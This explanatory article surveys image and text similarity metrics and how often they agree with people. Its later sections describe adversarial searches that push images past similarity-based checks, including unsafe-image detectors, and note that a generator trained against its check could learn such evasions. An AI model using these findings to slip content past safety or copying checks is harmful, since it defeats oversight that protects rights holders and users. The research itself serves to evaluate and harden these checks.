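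DreamSim itself joins the embeddings from three networks into one long list and uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Two of the networks are CLIP and an open version of it, and the third, DINO, learned from images without captions or labels. Fu and colleagues then adjusted a small fraction of the networks' parameters to fit the human choices. For a reference and two candidates at distances d₀ and d₁, the training minimises

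L = max(0, 0.05 − ȳ(d₀ − d₁))

where ȳ is 1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. Suppose people chose the second candidate, and the distances are 0.33 and 0.30. The order is already right, but the difference is only 0.03, so the loss is 0.02 and training pushes the distances further apart. Once the difference reaches 0.05, the loss is zero.

Adding 0.2 to both distances would not change DreamSim's loss, so anyone who uses it in a check still needs separate human data to set the threshold.

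On the part of NIGHTS held back for testing, the metrics agreed with people as follows.

| Metric | Agreement with people on NIGHTS (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| PSNR | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 70.7 |
| CLIP, best version | 83.1 |
| DINO, best version | 90.1 |
| The three networks joined, before tuning | 90.8 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 |

Tuning on human choices helped much more here than it had for LPIPS, cutting the error rate of the joined networks from 9.2 to 3.8 percent. But the resulting 96.2 percent accuracy should be compared with LPIPS's 92.4 percent on unanimous BAPPS questions, not with its 69.8 percent, because the voting had removed four fifths of the original sets. The pictures all came from one generator, and fewer than 0.5 percent show human faces, so the result is weak evidence that the metric can check portraits.

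Removing disagreement also removes differences between viewers. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) points out that such metrics represent a population average, and adapts DreamSim to each participant's judgments.

DreamSim gives the foreground of a picture more weight than the background. Fu and colleagues altered the pictures in various ways and counted how often DreamSim's choice changed. It changed more often when they replaced the foreground with noise than when they did the same to the background, and least often when they mirrored the reference. DreamSim would therefore suit a rule about keeping the same main subject, but it would be a poor fit for a rule that an edit must leave the background alone, or for medical images, where left and right matter.

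Tuning on NIGHTS also generally raised agreement with people on BAPPS, but lowered it on THINGS, a dataset in which people compare objects from different categories, such as animals and tools. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that quick judgments depend more on how things look than on what they are.

### Telling the metric which respect matters

Each of these metrics gives a pair of pictures the same score whether the rule is about colour, pose or anything else. A vision-language model takes both pictures and text, so it can be told what to compare. In the July 2026 study that the cow statue example comes from, Wang and colleagues tested how well this works and trained a new metric for the purpose.

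Wang and colleagues needed pictures that were alike in some aspects and different in others. A language model wrote three variations of a prompt, designed so that each picture would be the odd one out in some aspect. In a set of three golden retrievers, for example, one dog might be lying down while the others sit, another might be under a cloudy sky, and the third might have autumn trees behind it. An image generator made the pictures, and GPT-5.2 revised the list of aspects to match what they showed. For each aspect, five people then picked the odd one out or answered "can't tell". This produced 1,044,495 votes on 24,342 sets of pictures, with about ten aspects per set.

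To test existing vision-language models, the researchers showed them two pictures at a time, named an aspect, and asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 10. They averaged the ratings over both orders of the pictures, because order can affect these models' ratings. They took the picture left out of the highest-rated pair as the model's choice for the odd one out.

The new metric is called TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity). It starts from Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and learns to predict how people's votes divide among the three pictures. The predicted share for picture k is

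p(k) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_m exp(s_m / τ)

where s_k is the similarity of the other two pictures for the named aspect, and τ is a constant, 0.05 in the final models. If the three values of s are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the predicted shares are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. As with DreamSim, adding the same amount to all three similarities changes nothing, so the training does not set a threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tested the metrics on the outputs of 17 programs not used in training. These programs edit photographs, place a person in a new background, show a scene from a new camera position, or turn a picture into a 3D model. For these outputs, people made 2AFC choices, again for a named aspect.

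| Metric | Odd-one-out (%) | Outputs of unseen programs, 2AFC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | 50 |
| LPIPS | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding before tuning | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| TPIPS, best version | 64.7 | 79.3 |
| Human consensus | 67.5 | about 89 |

LPIPS and DreamSim do badly on the odd-one-out questions largely because they give the same answer for every aspect. When people judged which picture was most different overall, DreamSim agreed with them 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for a slightly simpler version of TPIPS. A company whose rule is about overall likeness may therefore gain little from the newer TPIPS, which also takes much more compute to run, but DreamSim is unsuitable for a rule about pose or lighting.

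On the odd-one-out questions, the best existing model scored 9.1 points below human consensus, and TPIPS reduced the gap to 2.8 points. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because human consensus, when corrected to count only pairs of different people, is roughly 59 percent, which is lower than TPIPS's score. TPIPS may therefore already agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

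On the unseen programs, tuning reduced the gap from 15.8 points, for the model that TPIPS started from, to 10.0. The best existing metric, SteerViT, scored 74.0 percent, a gap of about 15.3 points. Results on unseen programs are better evidence of how a check would perform in use, because a company's generator will rarely match the one that supplied the training pictures. Agreement also varied widely by task. For scenes shown from a new camera position, LPIPS, a metric from 2018, agreed with people 96.9 percent of the time, and TPIPS, the newest, agreed 96.6 percent of the time. For edited photographs, LPIPS scored 62.2 percent and TPIPS 72.5 percent.

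Telling a metric to compare one aspect of two images doesn't fully exclude the others. Wang and colleagues gave TPIPS a picture of two ducks and prompted it to compare only the number of objects. Other pictures of two ducks scored higher than pictures of two other things. Pictures with a different number of ducks scored much lower, so the instruction had some effect. The remaining overlap matters when a rule separates two aspects that usually go together. For example, a rule might allow a generator to draw an illustrator's favourite subjects but not in the illustrator's style. A style score that rises when the subject matches would then cause permitted images to be blocked.

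The study has other limits. Models proposed the aspects, so the data may lack some that people notice but models miss. The prompts came from a collection that favours attractive images, and the researchers say their annotators do not represent all viewers. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since TPIPS did almost as well on the odd-one-out questions with 60 percent of the training data as with all of it.

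### Do better vision models make better metrics?

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues found that, among the networks they compared, those that were better at classifying objects also tended to agree more with people about similarity, with a correlation of 0.64. They concluded that "a good feature is a good feature", meaning that whatever helps a network with one visual task helps it with others.

Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on BAPPS. Agreement with people rose with classification accuracy at first, then fell. ResNet-18 classified 52.0 percent of small test images correctly and scored 68.5 percent on BAPPS. EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3 percent correctly but scored only 67.2 percent on BAPPS. Both scored lower on BAPPS than the much older AlexNet. The best BAPPS score, 70.2 percent, came from a shallow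 network that the researchers had stopped training early, and it was as good as the scores of networks trained directly on the human judgments.

These differences look small, but a network with random weights already scores 64.3 percent, so the whole range is only about six points. Kumar and colleagues left the cause of the differences open. They tested a version of one possible explanation, that a good classifier learns to disregard changes that don't affect the category, such as blur in a photo of a dog, even though people can see them. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its agreement with people.

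Another possibility is that the goal of training matters more than the quality of the network. Discriminative training teaches a network to tell categories apart, while generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur. Earlier comparisons of the two used networks that also differed in design and data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept the design and data fixed for each test and varied only the mix of the two goals, using a setting α that runs from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). On all six tests of human likeness, the best network had an α between about 0.3 and 0.8.

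Four of the six tests depend on recognising categories, and a purely generative network isn't trained to name them, so its poor results there are expected. BAPPS is a fairer test because it needs no category names, and the best mix there was α = 0.6. The networks were small by current standards and the best mix differed from test to test, so the study doesn't establish a single way to build a better metric.

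It also includes a result that bears on thresholds. Part of BAPPS is a just-noticeable-difference test, which pairs each patch with a distorted version of it. Researchers sort all the pairs by the metric's distance and check whether the pairs that people took for identical come first. This is closer to what a similarity check does than a 2AFC trial is, because a single threshold has to work for many different pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues' best mixed network scored 57.5 percent and the best older network 58.4 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect sorting. Roughly, if a check passed every pair below some threshold as "no visible change", about four in ten of those pairs would on average be ones that people had told apart. Some of this is noise, since only three people judged each pair, but the result is much weaker than 92.4 percent.

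Large vision-language models do not reliably agree with people either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger models usually agreed more with people on the odd-one-out questions. Agreement for InternVL3.5, an open model, rose from 45.4 percent with 1 billion parameters to 54.2 percent with 14 billion. On the outputs of unseen programs, the same increase in size lowered its agreement from 65.8 to 57.0 percent. For scenes shown from a new camera position, the largest version agreed with people only 23.6 percent of the time, far worse than guessing, because it usually gave the higher rating to the picture that people thought less similar.

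How the researchers asked the question explains much of this failure. When they showed the same model the reference and both candidates together and asked which was closer, its agreement on those scenes rose to 86.5 percent. GPT-5.4 also improved with this format, from 73.7 to 77.9 percent across all the unseen programs. The largest InternVL3.5 model could evidently detect the differences but could not rate separate pairs consistently, which a similarity check needs it to do.

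## How do text metrics work, and how often do they agree with people?

A single small word can reverse the meaning of a text, so likeness of wording is a poor guide to likeness of meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, uses a trio of sentences that pulls the two apart:

- Original: "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity"
- Negation: "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity"
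- Paraphrase: "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity"

People rated the similarity between the original and the paraphrase at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric used to check a rule about meaning should therefore score the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the negation is.

### Four ways to compare two sentences

The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU, which researchers at IBM published in 2002 to score machine translations, takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the output and computes the share that also appears in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are these four shares, the score is

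BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. The negation shares seven of its eight words with the original, five of its seven two-word runs, three of its six three-word runs and one of its five four-word runs. Its score is (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4), or 0.5. The paraphrase shares no three-word run with the original, so it scores 0.

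ROUGE, a family of metrics from 2004 for scoring summaries, mostly counts in the other direction. Its simplest version measures the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. The negation contains all seven words of the original and scores a perfect 1, while the paraphrase contains five of them and scores 0.71.

BERTScore, from 2020, gives credit for near-synonyms. A language network computes an embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the embedding depends on the surrounding words. The metric matches every token x_i in the reference with the most similar token y_j in the output and averages the cosines:

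R = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

It then does the same starting from the output and combines the two averages with a harmonic mean. "Boost" can now count as a partial match for "help", but "not" is still one token among eight. Suppose identical words match at 0.95, words with no identical partner at 0.7, and "not" at 0.6. The negation then scores 0.93 and the paraphrase 0.87.

The third approach computes one embedding per sentence and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity. Cao ran the original, the paraphrase and the negation through nine such models. In eight, the negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase was. In the ninth, both had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original.

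The fourth is to ask a language model to judge. The model takes in both texts together with an instruction, so it can compare "may help" with "may not help" directly, whereas an embedding model compresses each sentence separately. A current language model should pick the paraphrase when asked which sentence makes the same claim as the original. It could defensibly pick the negation if asked only which sentence is "more similar", because the kind of similarity is left unspecified.

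| Method | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0 |
| ROUGE, share of the original's words | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore, with the assumed matches | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Sentence embeddings, range over nine models | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Language model asked about the claim (expected answer) | Different | Same |

A check that requires outputs to stay close to a reference text, with a similarity threshold of 0.9, would pass the negation with all nine embedding models and block the paraphrase with six of them.

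### Why opposites end up close together

Language networks learn what words mean largely from the words around them, and opposites appear near the same words. Suppose we count how often "hot" and "cold" appear next to "water", "weather" and "drink" in a collection of texts. If the counts are 4, 3 and 2 for "hot" and 3, 4 and 2 for "cold", and we use them as embeddings, the cosine similarity between the two words is 28/29, or about 0.97. These contexts indicate that both words describe temperature, but give little information about which means a high temperature and which a low one.

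Developers usually train sentence embedding models further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. This training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and away from those of other texts, often chosen at random. A random text is nearly always about a different topic, so the model can tell it from the right one by topic alone. Unless developers add negated sentences on purpose, training rarely penalises the model for ignoring "not".

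Human ratings can also favour topic. The 0.96 for the polar bear sentences comes from STSB, a widely used sentence similarity benchmark. On its scale, 0 means that two sentences are on different topics, 0.2 that they share only a topic, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. Cao points out that this scale mainly measures topic and doesn't treat negation separately. A person could reasonably give a sentence and its negation 0.6, so a metric can match the benchmark well and still be useless for checking whether a claim stays true.

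Some of the missing information is probably in the embeddings already but has too little influence on the cosine. Cao left the models unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. The reweighted embeddings handled negation significantly better. Cao recommends these weights only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic.

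### Errors on negation, roles and numbers

To measure how often errors like the one in the polar bear trio happen, Cao took pairs of sentences from STSB, used a program to negate the first sentence in each, and checked whether the models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. For pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, the negation was closer about 23 percent of the time on average. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it was closer 52 percent of the time.

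Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested a wider range of changes. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into text. From "The snake bites the tiger", for example, it can produce "The tiger bites the snake". A second network checks the results, and the researchers kept only those it classified as contradictions with more than 90 percent confidence. Two people reviewed 200 of the altered sentences and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98 percent. Across 29 embedding models, the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase this often:

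| Change to the sentence | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31 |
| Negating part of the sentence | 29 |
| Swapping roles | 21 |
| Leaving out a detail | 10 |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 9 |

The error rate depends heavily on how freely the paraphrase is worded. Li, Michail and colleagues tested models on one set of paraphrases that stay close to the original wording and another, written by ChatGPT, that departs from it. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it separated paraphrases from altered sentences. The best model fell from 0.95 on the close paraphrases to 0.80 on the free ones, and LaBSE, a popular multilingual model, fell from 0.97 to 0.54. A company that tests its check only on light edits could greatly overestimate how well it will work on text that a generator has rewritten from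 scratch.

General benchmarks only moderately predict which models avoid these errors. The ranking of the 29 models correlated at 0.54 with their ranking on MTEB, the standard collection of tests for text embeddings.

Text metrics also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the investor holds a 20 percent stake in the right answer and a 5 percent stake in the wrong one. On average, thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did best on decimals such as 0.8, at 62 percent, and no better than chance on four-digit numbers.

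This test requires more of embeddings than most stay-close checks do. To pass it, they have to reflect that 20 is more than 15, whereas a check on a summary only needs the score to drop when 20 percent becomes 5 percent. Deng and colleagues' results don't show how far the score would drop. It would have to fall below a threshold that still accepts accurate rewording, and the results for negation suggest that it often wouldn't.

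The problem is worse in longer texts, because a changed word is a smaller part of the whole. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" in a 44-word sentence about grants that may be available produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the sentences produced 0.98.

Text embeddings, like image embeddings, differ in scale. For pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2, most of the models in Cao's study gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. High scores for unrelated texts are a sign of anisotropy, meaning that a model's embeddings cluster in a narrow range of directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple test of whether cosine is reliable for a given model.

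### When the cosine is arbitrary

In some models, training doesn't determine the cosine between embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for recommender systems that use matrix factorisation. These systems learn an embedding for every user and every item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item with a dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. Developers then often reuse the item embeddings to find similar items by cosine.

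Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 2 + 1 = 3 for the first film and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second. Dividing every film's second coordinate by ten and multiplying every user's by ten leaves all predictions unchanged, but raises the cosine between the films from 0 to 0.98. Multiplying the films' coordinates and dividing the users' instead lowers it to −0.98.

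| Second coordinate | Film A | Film B | User | Predictions | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Films ÷ 10, users × 10 | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | (2, 10) | 3 and 1 | 0.98 |
| Films × 10, users ÷ 10 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | (2, 0.1) | 3 and 1 | −0.98 |

All three versions make the same recommendations, so no amount of data about what users watch can show which cosine is right.

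This freedom depends on how the system is trained. Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers, to stop the model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of embeddings, rescaling leaves it unchanged, and the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to the users' and items' embeddings separately, rescaling changes the penalty, and only one set of cosines minimises the error plus the penalty. Steck and colleagues prove both results for linear models. They note that even the unique cosines may not be the best measure of similarity. For deep networks, which include all current text embedding models, they expect similar or worse problems but don't prove it.

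*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the freedom disappears if training keeps every embedding at length 1. In the example, (1, 0.1) and (1, 10) have different lengths, so at most one could be allowed. According to Bouhsine, this protects CLIP and the widely used sentence-transformers models, which normalise embeddings during training. It doesn't protect recommenders trained on plain dot products, or models whose embeddings are scaled to length 1 only after training.

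Bouhsine's proof has a gap, though a minor one in practice. Scaled to length 1, the two films are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule this out, because the same rescaling would make it longer than 1. A real system has far more items than dimensions, so its items will almost always rule out such rescaling.

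The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues also write that cosine itself is not the cause, and one of their remedies is to train on cosine similarity directly. The rescaling argument is therefore a reason to find out how a model was trained, not to distrust every cosine. But the cosines from a model trained this way can still differ from people's judgments. Models like those in Cao's study are commonly trained on cosine similarity, and eight of the nine placed the negation closer than the paraphrase.

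### How often do embeddings agree with people?

The error rates above come from sentences that researchers built to be difficult. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, instead measured agreement on randomly paired words from an existing dataset. They also found an image for each word. On a public website, 115 people saw two pairs at a time and chose the pair whose members were more alike. Each person made 25 choices, for a total of 2,875. Some comparisons used only words, some only images, and some a mixture.

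The researchers compared these choices with the cosines from 12 embedding models. The seven text models agreed with people 57 to 69 percent of the time, and the five multimodal models, which handle both text and images, agreed about 52 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

These two ranges are not directly comparable, because the text models were tested only on the word comparisons, and the multimodal models on all three kinds. On the word comparisons, the multimodal models did even worse, and some fell below 50 percent. They did best on images, at 59 to 64 percent. Because there were only 100 different word comparisons, each text model's figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and most of the differences between those models could be due to chance.

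It would be easy to conclude that embeddings are barely better than a coin toss, but the people barely agreed with each other either. Li, Groos and Bent report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. When exactly two people had judged a comparison, they gave the same answer 52.8 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, so kappa was 0.056. For comparisons with exactly three judgments, kappa was 0.077.

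However, we can infer little about the word comparisons from these kappas. The 100 word comparisons received 919 judgments, or about nine each, while 672 mixed comparisons shared 917, so the comparisons with only two or three judgments must be almost entirely mixed ones. For comparisons with six or more judgments, which are mostly words with words or images with images, the reported spread of votes implies that two people agreed about 60 percent of the time. The text models' 57 to 69 percent is close to that. A low score here is therefore weak evidence that the models are bad and stronger evidence that the questions often have no clear answer, since most people would struggle to say which of two random pairs of words is more alike.

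The study also provides little evidence about checks on generated text. A single word has no negation, semantic roles or claim to preserve, so the errors that matter most for sentences can't appear.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models at rating the similarity of sentence pairs from existing benchmarks. It scored both by how well their rankings matched the benchmarks' own labels. In English, people scored 83.1 and the best model 88.5, where 100 is a perfect match. In Arabic, people scored 67.5 and the best model 40.9. Each dataset had 30 to 50 pairs, and a single person rated the Arabic ones, but the gap in Arabic is wide enough to take seriously. A check that works well on a company's English output may need separate testing in every other language.

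El Assadi and colleagues found that models often beat people on tasks where people disagreed with each other, and they suspect that the models had learned the quirks of the labels. The English result therefore doesn't mean that models understand similarity better than people do.

### Language models as judges

Rules about text often concern ideas rather than wording. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, EACL 2026) tested metrics on similarity of ideas, using comments that teachers and language models had written on students' mathematical reasoning and essays. Experienced educators read three comments on the same work at a time and picked the one whose ideas differed most, ignoring tone and length. Ten educators made 640 choices about mathematics, and seven made 458 about essays.

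The researchers tested 36 automated methods. They measured how far each method's predicted vote shares were from the experts' actual votes, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no agreement).

| Method | Mathematics | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each comment | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embedding (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
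| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Most methods did little better than assigning each comment an equal chance. Nam and colleagues report that language-model judges came 11 to 18 percent closer to the experts, and the averages in the table imply about 13 percent closer for mathematics and 17 percent for essays. As a judge on mathematics, GPT-4.1 picked the experts' choice 70.6 percent of the time on questions the experts had found easy and 44.1 percent on those they had found hard, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

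The scoring method makes embeddings look worse than they are. To turn three cosines into predicted votes for the odd one out, the researchers gave each comment a share equal to the cosine between the other two comments divided by the sum of all three cosines. Suppose the cosines are 0.95 for A and B, 0.90 for A and C, and 0.85 for B and C. Comment C is the odd one out, but the predicted shares for A, B and C are 31.5, 33.3 and 35.2 percent. If every expert picks C, the distance between the predicted and actual votes is still 0.64, almost the same as for an equal split. An embedding could therefore rank every trio correctly and still score poorly because its cosines are all high.

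The judges' advantage doesn't depend entirely on this problem. In an earlier version of the study, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) avoided it by comparing rankings of pairs. The judges' correlations with experts were still 9 to 30 percent higher than those of the other methods.

It is also unclear how much of the judges' remaining error is real. A score of 0.650 for an equal split is exactly what the formula gives when all the votes on a trio go to one comment. That suggests most of the mathematics trios had only one expert's vote. If so, the data can't show how often a second expert would have agreed. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models may agree more closely with the experts.

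Style easily affects embedding similarity scores. Nam and colleagues took the two mathematics comments with the lowest average similarity scores and rewrote them more formally without changing their content. The scores from five embedding models rose by 17 to 82 percent, while those from two language-model judges changed by 5 percent or less. Two comments are too few to measure the effect reliably, but the result suggests that checking a rule about ideas requires a metric that can be instructed to ignore tone.

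The gap between judges and embeddings is similar for stories. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems decided which of two plot summaries was more like a third. In the paper's example, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. The closer match is a story in which a stranger finds and returns a lost ring, not one in which a man finds his own backpack. The best system that compared stories directly, a language model that voted several times, agreed with people 78 percent of the time. The best embedding system reached 72 percent, after a language model had reduced each story to its course of events. Simple word overlap reached 56 percent.

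These figures probably understate how well language models do on ordinary stories, because the organisers kept only trios on which two language models had disagreed. In a pilot without this filter, language models did very well. The selected trios were hard for people too. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator would give the right answer about 78 percent of the time, the same as the winning system.

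In both studies the judges compared items side by side. They seem to be worse at scoring pairs separately, as InternVL3.5 was with pictures. Nam and colleagues found that language models agreed with experts less when scoring each pair's similarity than when picking the odd one out. When El Assadi and colleagues asked nine language models to rate sentence pairs on a numerical scale, the best scored 75.0, slightly below people (76.5) and the best embedding model (77.1). Replacing an embedding with a judge may therefore improve a threshold-based check much less than the side-by-side results suggest.

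## What happens when someone searches for cases where the metric and people disagree?

The agreement rates so far come from items that nobody adjusted to mislead a particular metric. Even the negated sentences, which researchers built to be difficult, followed a grammatical rule and were not adjusted in response to a metric's scores. A deliberate search changes an item repeatedly and keeps the changes that move the score further from people's judgment.

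Such a search can find two kinds of error. An over-sensitive metric reports a large change where people see none, and an over-invariant metric reports little or no change where people see an important one. Over-sensitivity is most dangerous under a stay-away rule, because a copy of a protected drawing can pass as a different picture after an alteration people can't see. Over-invariance is most dangerous under a stay-close rule, because an output can lose something important and still score as faithful.

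### Changes that people can't see

A faint change can move a score a long way because its effects add up over many pixels. For small changes, the effect on the score is roughly the sum of the effects of the individual pixel values. A colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If all of them matter equally and each moves up or down at random by the same tiny amount, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √12,288, or 111, times the effect of one value. A search can instead choose the direction for each value so that every effect lowers the score, which makes the total 12,288 times the effect of one value. The score then moves about 111 times as far, but a person sees the same faint noise in both versions.

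Ghildyal and Liu measured how often this reverses a metric's choice. For each of the 12,227 unanimous BAPPS questions, they took the patch the metric scored as closer to the original and searched for a faint change that would make the metric choose the other patch. The table shows results from a standard search method that uses the metric's gradient (how the score responds to each pixel value) and changes no value by more than 4 of the 255 brightness levels. WaDIQaM and DISTS are learned metrics from 2018 and 2020, respectively. The last column gives the share of all questions the metric got right both before and after the search.

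| Metric | Right before the search (%) | Right answers reversed (%) | Right before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 24 | 61 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 38 |
| WaDIQaM | 83.3 | 100 | 0 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8 | 88 | 11 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 72 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4 | 78 | 20 |

LPIPS with AlexNet agrees with people most often before the search, but afterward plain L2 distance is right on three times as many questions as LPIPS. A small change to a picture can't change its L2 distance from any other picture by more than the size of the change, so it can reverse L2's answer only when the two distances being compared were already nearly equal. A neural network has no such guaranteed limit unless its designers build one in.

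More accurate metrics were often more fragile, but DISTS is an exception. It compares statistics of whole pictures instead of matching them position by position, which may make its score harder to change with scattered edits. But its advantage depends on the kind of search. When Ghildyal and Liu changed a single pixel by any amount, they reversed 67 percent of DISTS's right answers and 82 percent of LPIPS's, but only 18 percent of SSIM's.

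The reversal rate also depends on how different the two candidates are. On a set of 256-by-256 pictures where more than 85 percent of people preferred the same candidate, the gradient search reversed 73 percent of LPIPS's correct rankings, 6 percent of L2's and 4 percent of DISTS's. On larger pictures from an image-compression contest, it reversed nearly all of LPIPS's, 80 percent of L2's and 33 percent of DISTS's. The researchers suggest the first set was harder to flip because its candidates differed more clearly. For a similarity check, this means outputs that score close to the threshold are the easiest to push across it.

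Ghildyal and Liu inspected the altered patches themselves and measured the change in pixel values, but they did not run a new study to confirm that people's choices stayed the same. For LPIPS with AlexNet, the change averaged 1.3 brightness levels, which is almost certainly too faint to change anyone's choice where all five people had agreed. The single-pixel result is less certain, because a viewer could notice a stray dot in such a small patch.

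An attacker doesn't always need access to the metric. The single-pixel search used only the metric's scores. In another test, Ghildyal and Liu slightly warped patches until LPIPS with AlexNet reversed its choice, kept 2,726 that looked unchanged, and tested 18 other metrics on them. Depending on the metric, the warping alone reversed 2 to 31 percent of the right answers. Adding faint pixel changes, also designed against LPIPS, raised the range to 10 to 43 percent. On the 256-by-256 pictures, a similar test with pixel changes alone reversed at most 11 percent. Keeping the choice of metric secret therefore helps, but some alterations designed for a well-known public metric will still work against the secret one.

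### Newer metrics and the effect on a threshold

These reversals show that a metric's ranking can change, but a similarity check depends on the score itself. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) measured how far the score can move. For each of 500 photographs, they searched for a faint change that would move its DreamSim embedding as far as possible. An unaltered copy has a DreamSim distance of 0 from its original, while the altered copies averaged about 0.6. The researchers also show plainly different pictures that are just as far apart.

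A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine of 0.4, so a stay-away check that blocks everything above 0.8 would let the average altered copy through. An exact duplicate is the only case such a check would seem certain to catch.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also tested DreamSim's choices on NIGHTS, this time altering only the reference image. The columns give the total size of the change. On a 224-by-224 colour picture, a change of size 2 averages about 1.3 brightness levels per colour value, and a change of size 0.5 averages a third of a level.

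| Metric | No change (%) | Size 0.5 (%) | Size 1 (%) | Size 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so most of these results are far worse than chance. DreamSim combines the other three networks, yet at every size shown it was easier to mislead than DINO or OpenCLIP alone. A search only has to change the combined score, and it can do that through whichever network responds most.

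More recently, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same fragility in models that had not been tuned on human choices. When each pixel value in the reference image could change by up to 4 brightness levels, DINO's agreement with people on NIGHTS fell from 90.2 to 1.1 percent. Two versions of CLIP fell from 81.7 and 85.1 percent to zero.

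Croce and colleagues also tested a use that is close to a real stay-away rule. They detected unsafe images by finding the pictures in a collection that were most similar to each one. With unaltered pictures, CLIP and DreamSim were right more than 90 percent of the time. They then searched for changes of up to 8 brightness levels that would make unsafe pictures count as safe, and accuracy fell below 40 percent for every existing metric they tried. A version of CLIP that they had trained to resist such changes was still right 75 percent of the time.

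How much this matters for an image generator depends on who controls the pixels. Someone who uploads pictures to a website can alter every pixel before the site's check runs, but a hosted generator's check examines the picture exactly as the generator made it, so a user who types requests has no chance to alter it first. That user can still alter a photo before uploading it for editing, and the uploaded photo is often the reference for the comparison. The generator controls every pixel of its output, so training it against the check could produce the same kinds of changes without a human attacker.

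### Different pictures with nearly the same score

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, argued that to match human judgment, a metric must give a large distance when people see a large difference between two pictures, and a small distance when people see them as similar. They showed that LPIPS violates both conditions.

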